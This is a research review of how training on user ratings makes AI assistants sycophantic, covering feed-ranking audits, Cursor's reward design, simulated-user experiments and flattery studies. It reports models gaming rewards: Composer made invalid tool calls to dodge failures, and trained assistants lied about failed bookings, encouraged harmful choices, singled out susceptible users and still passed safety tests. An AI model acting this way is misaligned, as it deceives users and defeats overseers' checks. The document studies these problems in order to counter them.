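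The experiment used invented people from a public collection, whose preferences are easier to infer than real people's, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect a smaller effect in ordinary use. Still, the result makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory in the GPT-4o update more plausible. A company whose model agrees with users more after a release can't assume that ratings caused the change.

### Engagement and what people say they want

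Social media companies have used engagement as a training signal for much longer than AI companies have. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want to see the posts that hold their attention. Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and lingering on a post for at least two minutes.

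In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

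This design separates the algorithm's effect from people's own choice of whom to follow. An earlier version of the study, which Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) released under the same title, gives the size of each effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed normally vary:

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
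| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feeling about their own political side | +0.08 SD |
| Reader's feeling about their political opponents | −0.17 SD |

If anger followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 SD would mean the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. The other effects are small, and each participant judged only about 20 tweets.

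Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose, yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. A company that relied on time spent would conclude that the ranked feed served its users better and would miss this exception for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier. They reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to keep the versions that bring users back, and that pleasant feelings would bring users back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. An A/B test that selects for return visits therefore doesn't reliably select for how people want to feel.

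The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets they had already collected, using the ones each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have contained more posts that matched the person's existing views. This matters for AI assistants because sycophancy is a bias towards agreeing with the user. Asking people what they want, instead of observing what they do, might remove content that upsets them but preserve or even strengthen that bias.

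A ranking algorithm can only choose among posts that other people have written. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, so training can push it towards whatever gets the best reaction, even if nobody has written anything like it before.

### Live feedback in coding tools

Coding tools offer a contrast, since a program either works or doesn't. Cursor trains its models on users' live reactions. Its Tab model, which suggests the next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson and colleagues. At that volume, one account has almost no influence on the average, and nearly everything the model learns comes from tendencies that many programmers share.

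The reward for Composer, the company's model for larger tasks, seems to work reasonably well. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from real use. Jackson and colleagues report that, in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the new versions' edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Edit survival is a better measure than a thumbs-up because the programmer has had time to find out whether the edit works. But the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new versions also responded 10.3% faster, so some users may have complained less because they waited less.

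Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its reward. The model often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

If success earns a reward of +1 and failure −1, a model with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 when it tries. A broken call earns 0, which is higher, because the system throws the example away. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

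The earlier problem with clarifying questions arose the same way, since Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. A per-user limit would not have helped with either problem, but both came from a flaw in how the company calculated the reward, not from a bias in what programmers liked. Cursor found these problems because they had visible symptoms, such as a falling rate of edits. A model that praised a poor design would be harder to detect, because the code might run well for months.

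Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. This would weaken the protection against individuals, because each person's share of the feedback grows as the group shrinks. If everyone gives one rating between −1 and +1, one person can move the average by at most 0.04 in a firm of 50, compared with 0.0002 among 10,000 users. Any habit the whole firm shares, good or bad, would also pass into its version without outside ratings to dilute it.

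### Why these records can't establish cause

Among rated Claude conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before that increase, but the timing is not enough to conclude that training on user feedback made the newer models worse.

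Sharma and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. The increase was gradual, over several months, whereas a new model should produce a sudden jump. A shift towards riskier subjects explains only part of it, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models could produce the increase by themselves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about simple failures, such as broken code. If a new model eliminates 300 of those complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7% (50 of the remaining 700), although no user has had a worse conversation.

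The Twitter audit comes closest to isolating a cause, because it compares two feeds for the same person at the same moment. The difference between them must come from how Twitter selected the tweets. But the algorithm combined many predictions, so the audit can't show which of them favoured angry posts. Similarly, Cursor's A/B tests can show that users reacted better to one version than to another, but not which part of the reward was responsible.

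A company would have to randomly assign users a validating or a frank answer to the same kind of question to find out whether validation itself earns a thumbs-up. It would also have to train two copies of the model that differ only in whether they learn from those ratings, and compare them to see how the ratings change the model.

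## Controlled experiments: training on feedback, and what flattery does to people

Researchers have tested how ratings change a model by training models on feedback from simulated users. In separate experiments, they tested whether real people approve of flattery, without training any models.

### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only ratings of individual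 answers, not comparisons between two, so it suits the data that chat products collect.

They ran this in four settings:

| Setting | What earned a thumbs-up | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error, which the user can't see | To claim that the booking had worked, ignore the error, or talk the user out of the trip |
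| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers because the method finds new behaviour only through chance variation in the model's answers. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

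The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows how training responds to such ratings but gives little evidence of how common they are. Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice setting unrealistic, because its users enjoy the harmful step and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The booking setting doesn't rely on that assumption. Users who can't see that a booking failed will be pleased to hear that it succeeded, so limiting each user's influence would not remove the reward for lying.

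### A small group that the model can recognise

Many people prefer a difficult truth from a therapist, so the assumption that every user would reward encouragement is least plausible in the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with a mixed population, where as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else. The background text for the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

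This weakens an assumption in the earlier arithmetic, where one average decided what the model learned. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users rate an encouraging answer +1 and the other 9,800 rate it −1. The overall average is −0.96, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would learn to stop encouraging people. But an assistant's answer depends on the conversation. If the 200 write differently from the rest, the assistant can learn a separate answer for them, based on their average of +1. Limiting each user to one rating changes neither average. A shared bias can therefore cause drift even when most users don't have it, as long as most users in some group with similar conversations do.

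The protection against attackers also weakens, as it does whenever few people rate, because only the ratings of similar conversations dilute an attacker's.

Paid raters are less of a problem here. The model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal a great deal about themselves while asking for help.

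Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even the models trained on users who all rewarded harm often scored no worse than the original, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. A random sample of 500 real conversations from that population would contain about ten with susceptible users, and a test of invented questions might contain none.

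### Safeguards that failed

The researchers added ordinary safety data to every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Williams and colleagues also tried using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tested four versions, including one that graded harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by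 asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed much of the harm. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the harmful behaviour, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from the borderline conversations that got through. These looked acceptable individually but together pushed the assistant in one direction.

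Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers let a model from the therapy setting write out its thoughts before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that this written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

These conditions were severe because, apart from the added safety data, the training rewarded only simulated approval and continued until approval stopped rising. A company that mixes a weak signal from thumbs ratings with stronger signals for accuracy and safety might get a much milder result.

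### How much sycophancy comes before preference training

In real training pipelines, a model learns from example answers before *preference training*, in which it learns from comparisons between answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were the first to study the preference data, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Many researchers then assumed that preference training was the main cause of sycophancy.

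Yang and colleagues tested this on three families of open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues with it. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated. ELEPHANT measures how often it validates people and accepts their framing when they ask for advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers just before and just after preference training.

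| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Perez | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Before preference training, every model already had at least 92% of the score it had afterwards. The score rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was about +0.3 points. The largest single rise after the example-answer stage was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the Perez test. It came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers whose correctness a program can check.

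This is the strongest evidence against blaming preferences, but the 92% figure makes the effect look smaller than it may be. It comes from Tülu 3 on the Perez test, where the score rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. The share of answers that did not side with the user fell from 15.2% to 8.0%, so the odds of agreement roughly doubled. The same change in odds would take a model from 30% agreement to about 47%. However, the high starting score can't explain the comparisons in which the score fell.

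Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that goes with agreeing, checked that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each training dataset triggers it. Example answers and preference data triggered it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers. In all three model families, the four datasets that triggered it most consisted of example answers.

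More examples don't necessarily have more influence, because preference training depends on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. In all three families, the preferred answers triggered the pattern more strongly. So the comparisons did lean towards agreement, but not enough to raise most of the scores.

### Where the preferences came from

For two of the three families, software rather than people made these choices. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the roughly 260,000 comparisons that OLMo 3 learned from. In 125,000 of them, the answer written by a large model, Qwen3-32B, is always labeled better than the one from its much smaller relative, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 are longer, mostly artificial conversations. Tülu 3's comparisons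 all came from a similar judging process.

Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly and had the user object to the answer in one of 11 ways, some gentle and some forceful. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

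The researchers traced most of the increase to the Qwen pairs. The large Qwen model is 22.5 times as likely as the small one to back down when challenged. A model trained only on these pairs backed down 35% of the time. When the researchers kept the same questions and answers but swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of source models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of backing down accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the model trained on their answers backed down.

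Hardly anything in the data looks like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11, and the preferred answer doesn't wrongly back down in any of those. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect. The tendency was spread thinly over the dataset, much as a shared bias is spread over honest users, so there was no small set of contributions to remove or cap. Ordinary training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so much of the effect depends on comparing them with the rejected answers.

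The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Here is what each found about the effect of preference training on giving in to a user's objection:

| Study | Tülu 3 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Fell from 50.9% to 45.1% | OLMo 3 rose from 60.5% to 63.8% |
| Blank and colleagues | Fell slightly | OLMo 3 rose from 12% to 32% |
| Yao and colleagues | Fell | OLMo 2 rose |

All three agree on the direction, which depends on the training recipe. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on answers from the two Qwen models, its rate more than doubled instead of falling.

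The size of the effect in OLMo 3 is still in dispute. Yang and colleagues tested it on open-ended mathematical and medical questions, with rebuttals that escalated to cited sources, and it already gave in 60% of the time before preference training. That high starting point doesn't fully explain why they found a smaller effect than Blank, because the odds of giving in also rose less, by a factor of 1.15 compared with about 3.5 in Blank's test.

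Yao and colleagues, who traced deference to a claim in the question back to the first stage of training, explain one way such scores mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its confidence in the original answer. A claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 towards a wrong answer will change the model's answer if the right answer led by 1, but not if it led by 4. In the models they studied, the later training stages multiplied this lead by 2 to 20. So a model can change its answers less often while giving the user's opinion just as much weight, and a test that counts changed answers will show an improvement.

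Follow-up messages had a different effect. When the user objected without giving a reason, the base models (those trained only on text) mostly kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and, depending on the model, 6–52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user proposed a wrong answer in a follow-up, the models that had been through the later training stages adopted it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence was in the original question. This habit was already present after the example-answer stage, which supports Yang's view that it doesn't start in preference training.

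### Why the GPT-4o update could still be different

These results are compatible with OpenAI's explanation for the GPT-4o update, for two reasons.

The first is the data. The comparisons for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 record what other models wrote or preferred, not what users with a stake in the answer preferred. The thumbs ratings in GPT-4o's update came from the people who had asked the questions, often about their own lives and work. A model could become less sycophantic when trained on GPT-4.1's judgements and more sycophantic when trained on its users' ratings.

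The second is what each study compares. Yang and colleagues measured the total effect of one training stage on models that had not yet been through it. OpenAI changed the mix of reward signals for a model already in use. In the earlier example with two signals, training made the model less agreeable when user feedback had half the weight and more agreeable when it had 70%. Someone who studied only the first mix would correctly report that preference training reduced sycophancy. An average over several mixes doesn't show what happens when a company changes one of them.

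Yang and colleagues acknowledge limits that support the same conclusion. Their models are small, and many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears before preference training could therefore be copied from models that learned it through preference training. A preliminary check did not support this explanation, since a public dataset of human preferences triggered the agreeing pattern less than either kind of training data did.

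If Yang and colleagues are right about the main source of flattery, a per-user limit is even less useful than the theory suggests, because much of the flattery would remain even if the company discarded every rating. They also argue that developers, who choose the training data, may then bear more of the responsibility than users.

### What people reward

We also need to know whether users prefer answers that harm them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how often 11 widely used models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, endorse a user's actions.

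They compared the models with people on three sets of posts:

- **General requests for advice** (3,027). The models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The preprint doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, so the models' rate could be 57% or 86%.
- **Posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?"** (2,000), all chosen because the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models said that the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of them.
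- **Statements about harmful, deceptive or irresponsible acts** (about 6,500). The models endorsed 47%.

For general advice and harmful acts, the rate counts only answers that clearly endorse or clearly reject the action. The typical model gave such an answer to fewer than a third of the general questions and about a fifth of the harmful statements. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern when they count the rest, however. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers kept only posts with a verdict against the writer. Many individual readers would presumably have been more lenient.

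They then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people read a story about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and read an AI response. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half got an assistant instructed to treat their actions as justified, and half got one instructed to treat them as unjustified. The table shows how those with the flattering assistant differed from the rest.

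| Outcome | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its moral character | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

*Science* later published the study. KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, an NPR report from 2026, gives the same figures for the Reddit posts, the harmful acts, people's belief that they were right and their willingness to make amends.

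This experiment avoids two limitations of the Claude ratings, which came from users who had chosen to rate and whom the researchers couldn't tell apart. It assigned people to assistants at random and collected one set of answers from each person. A company that perfectly enforced a limit of one rating per user would collect the same kind of data, and the flattering assistant still got higher ratings. The result also held across age, personality and attitude to AI, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible.

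People didn't seem to notice the flattery, since the two groups described the assistant as objective or fair about equally often. The flattering assistant also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why its users felt less need to apologise.

The main weakness is that the second assistant wasn't an honest adviser either, because it condemned the user's behaviour whatever they described. The 25% is the difference between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong, and some of it may come from the second group becoming too hard on themselves. Also, nobody judged who was right in the participants' real conflicts. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of situation, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

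### Comparison with a neutral assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering assistant did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The questions differed from those in the earlier study, but they were similar enough for this result to suggest that the condemning assistant produced part of that study's effect.

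The main trial lasted three weeks. It assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, and those with an assistant discussed personal topics with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering assistant:

- felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice;
- became nearly as willing to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask close friends and family;
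- were slightly less satisfied with their real social life, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale;
- spent as much time with other people, and were no less humble about their own opinions.

The drop in satisfaction is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the neutral group was more satisfied than about 58% of the flattered group. The researchers also planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

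Other work suggests that pleasure in the moment doesn't lead to lasting benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a personal relationship with the user with AI that avoided one. People felt about 2.5 percentage points better during conversations with the relationship-seeking AI, but after a month there was no detectable difference in their emotional and social health. Seeking a bond is different from agreeing with someone's mistakes, so this is only indirect evidence about sycophancy.

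### Are people entitled to an assistant that flatters them?

Many users would object that this is their own business. They are adults who like the assistant as it is, and they would find it paternalistic for a company to train it to contradict them for their own good.

Ibrahim and colleagues provide some support for this. They let 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging assistants without labels and asked which one they would most like to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices, and the people who picked it mostly said that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They may have judged it accurately. In a separate experiment, people rated the flattering assistant higher for emotional support but no higher for practical advice, so someone who wanted comfort from it may have had no reason to complain.

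The line between flattery and good service is also unclear. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the common ways to measure sycophancy and found that none of them measures how people perceive the behaviour. They also point out that sycophancy is hard to separate from personalisation. If a model adapts its career advice to someone who says family matters more to them than money, an automated test could count that as sycophancy. Their criticism applies to the training-stage studies, which all rely on software to decide what is sycophantic.

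The evidence of harm is also limited. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions immediately after one conversation, so they didn't find out whether anyone apologised, lost a friend or later wished that the assistant had been more honest. Finding out would have been hard, because they told participants at the end that the assistant's opinion had been assigned at random. Ibrahim's trial followed people for three weeks and the relationship study for a month, but neither result shows whether people regretted a particular decision. Some Claude users did regret messages they had sent on its advice and rated those conversations poorly, but nobody knows what share of flattered users feel this way.

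There are still reasons to reject the objection as a defence of training on ratings. The participants who called the flattering assistant "objective" can't have chosen flattery knowingly, because they mistook comfort for an impartial opinion. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might prefer flattery less if a product made it visible. A company could test this by telling users which kind of assistant they have.

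Advice about a quarrel also affects the other person involved. If a user becomes less willing to apologise, the friend or partner suffers too, but the thumbs-up records only what the user thought of the answer.

Even if people are entitled to choose flattery for themselves, they aren't entitled to choose it for everyone. In Ibrahim's experiment, 45.4% picked a neutral or challenging assistant. If a company trains one model on everybody's ratings, the preferences of the other 54.6% affect the answers this large minority gets. A setting that each person can change would respect users' choices and stop one group's taste from affecting another group's answers. But it would also give the most flattering assistant to the people who want it most, and, like the 2% in Williams and colleagues' study, they may be the people it harms most.

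## Defences that change the feedback or the reward

A company can keep learning from its users without taking their approval at face value. It can reduce the influence of user feedback as a whole, subtract reward for agreeing with mistakes, collect feedback differently, correct it afterwards or replace it. These defences act on the shared preference, which a per-user limit leaves alone. Some have had real tests and others are only proposals:

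| Defence | Testing so far |
|---|---|
| Limit the weight of all user feedback | A live test at Meta, without a test of sycophancy |
| Penalise agreement with false claims | Selection among ready-made answers. The minimal version is only a proposal |
| Use raters other than the person who asked | Comparisons between existing datasets |
| Collect ratings after the outcome | Training with simulated outcomes, and a study with 200 people |
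| Audit the data and reweight it | Proposal only |
| Use written principles or AI judges | Training experiments, with mixed results |
| Count only approval shared across groups | In use for notes on X. For training assistants, treated here as a proposal |

### Limiting the weight of the whole signal

A per-user limit restricts each person's share of the user feedback. A company can also restrict how much of the total reward comes from user feedback. In the earlier example with two signals, user feedback favoured agreement by a gap of u, and an accuracy signal favoured correction by a gap of a. If user feedback gets a weight of w and accuracy gets the rest, training favours correction as long as

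w < a / (a + u).

The limit was about 60% in that example, but it is zero where nothing measures accuracy, so no single weight suits every request. A company would have to measure both gaps for each kind of request and set the weight accordingly.

A signal's stated weight can also mislead, because its influence depends on how much its scores vary. If user scores vary ten times as much as accuracy scores, a weight of 10% gives the two signals about equal influence. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the signal that had restrained GPT-4o's sycophancy, so a company has to recheck the balance whenever it adds or changes a signal.

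Meta has published a live test of such a weight. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers in the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji from the user. They used it to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

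| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes increased because users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. At a weight of 0.3 it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 removed about two thirds of the extra hearts but less than 40% of the extra goodbyes, so lowering the weight doesn't necessarily reduce a side effect in proportion.

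Han and colleagues tried several values for the weight and preferred 0.1. But they compared the results on hearts, helpfulness, safety and tone, so their test can't show which weight would prevent sycophancy. Three results were warning signs: the model became more cheerful, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but left this for future work.

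If most users share the bias, even a small weight on their feedback can be too large. If the combined gap is +0.02 in favour of agreement, one update with an optimisation pressure of β = 10 raises a model's rate of agreement with false claims from 30% to 34%, and ten updates raise it to 76%. The weight has to be low enough to bring the gap to zero or below.

### Penalising agreement with false claims

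A company can also leave the ratings as they are and subtract something from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction. They consider every policy that agrees with the false claim no more often than the starting policy does, and pick the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Their Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one, and that training reaches it if the company replaces the reward r with

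r(x, y) − λA(x, y),

where A is again 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

In the 60–40 example, agreeing answers have a reward of 0.405 and corrections have a reward of 0. So m₁ is e^(0.405β), m₀ is 1, and λ is 0.405 for any β. Subtracting λ gives both kinds of answer the same reward, so a model that started out agreeing 30% of the time still does. Without the penalty, it would agree 39% of the time at β = 1 and 96% at β = 10.

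The penalty reduces the probability of all agreeing answers by the same factor, relative to corrections. The model can therefore still learn which corrections users prefer, such as kind or clearly explained ones.

When rewards vary, a company can't determine the penalty from the average reward gap. In the earlier example with a few grovelling answers, the average gap was −0.134, so a company relying on it would add no penalty. But at β = 1 the formula gives a penalty of 0.51, because training would drop the grovelling answers and promote the politely supportive ones.

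Computing λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. This controls only the average rate of agreement. Suppose the reward gap is 0.6 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the other half, and the model initially agrees 30% of the time on both. At β = 5, a single penalty of 0.44 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% where the gap is 0.6 and falls to 11% where it is 0.2.

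The main weakness is that a person, or more likely software, has to decide which answers agree with the user. People often imply a false belief without stating it, and an answer can support it through what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy, and that training against it may exploit its systematic errors. The next table shows how serious this can be, using the 60–40 example with a penalty of 0.405 and β = 10. It assumes that users like undetected agreement as much as the obvious kind.

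| Agreeing answers the detector misses at the start | Real rate of agreement after training | Rate the detector reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 1% | 40% | 25% |
| 5% | 62% | 15% |
| 10% | 74% | 10% |

Training moves the model towards the agreeing answers that escape the penalty. The reported rate of agreeing answers falls as the real rate rises, so a company that checked its work with the same detector would think the defence had succeeded. Weak pressure does much less damage. At β = 1, a detector that misses 10% of agreeing answers lets the real rate rise only to 31%.

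Papadatos and Freedman tested a similar penalty earlier, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, weighted so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward, which kept the original reward dominant.

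They then asked an open model for comments on 300 poems, told it whether the user liked or disliked each one, and applied best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers made the comments follow the user's opinion more closely with the ordinary reward and less closely with the penalty.

This is encouraging, but best-of-N selection is an easier test than reinforcement learning. It only chooses among answers the model already writes, while reinforcement learning can make rare answers common over many rounds, including any that the probe scores wrongly. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle. Comments on the poems also had no right answer, so the experiment shows that a penalty can stop comments from following the user's taste, which differs a little from stopping agreement with false claims.

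Even a perfect version of the minimal penalty only prevents an increase in how often a model agrees with false claims. A model that starts out agreeing with 90% of them would still do so afterwards.

### Asking somebody else

The person who asked a question may be a poor judge of an answer that contradicts them, so the company could ask others to rate it. How much this helps depends on how common the mistake is. Suppose people who share a user's misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 90% of the time, and people who know better choose that answer 40% of the time, out of kindness. When the raters are the users who asked, all of them share the misconception, and the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If only 20% of outside raters share it, choices split evenly and the gap disappears. If 60% share it, 70% of choices still go to the agreeing answer, and the gap is about 0.85.

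The three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited don't settle whether outsiders are less biased toward agreement than people who judge answers to their own questions. One group of outsiders preferred agreement more than those people did, and the other preferred it less. The researchers recommend representative groups of annotators and more diverse samples, but they didn't test whether either would make a trained model less sycophantic.

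Paid raters can also share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that quality checks based on agreement between raters won't remove a bias that comes from shared working conditions. Raters who are worn down in the same way will tend to agree with each other. To look for such a bias, a company would need records of workload, breaks and previous tasks, which public datasets usually lack.

### Asking later

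A company could instead wait to ask for feedback until users know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. The customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant to learn which products had it. During training, a language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In one version it judged them immediately, and in the other it first learned whether the purchase met the customer's needs.

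The outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the product, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. The model trained on immediate feedback learned to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution.

The researchers then had 200 people use the two trained assistants:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
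| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediately after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both assistants, so thumbs ratings collected then would have given the company almost no reason to prefer the honest one, however many people responded.

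The experiment relied on a hidden list of each product's real features, so the simulator knew whether the customer had got what they wanted. No such list exists for a decision to leave a partner or confront a colleague. A language model would have to guess the outcome, and it might share the assistant's mistakes. Training on later feedback also reduced sycophancy in general only slightly. On a public benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained on later feedback 0.667.

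Real conversations contain some evidence about outcomes. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues counted regret only if the user linked their action to the assistant's influence. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" counts, but "I made a terrible decision last week" does not. A company could treat messages like the first as delayed thumbs-down ratings, though the researchers used the rule only to measure harm.

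This signal would be one-sided, and it would also be sparse, since very few of the conversations showed signs of such harm. The rule also requires a link to something the assistant did in the same conversation, so it would miss a user who starts a new chat a week later to deal with the consequences. The Claude ratings showed that people who never discover that the advice was wrong keep approving of it. If most users share a mistake and never find out, later ratings will contain the same bias as immediate ones.

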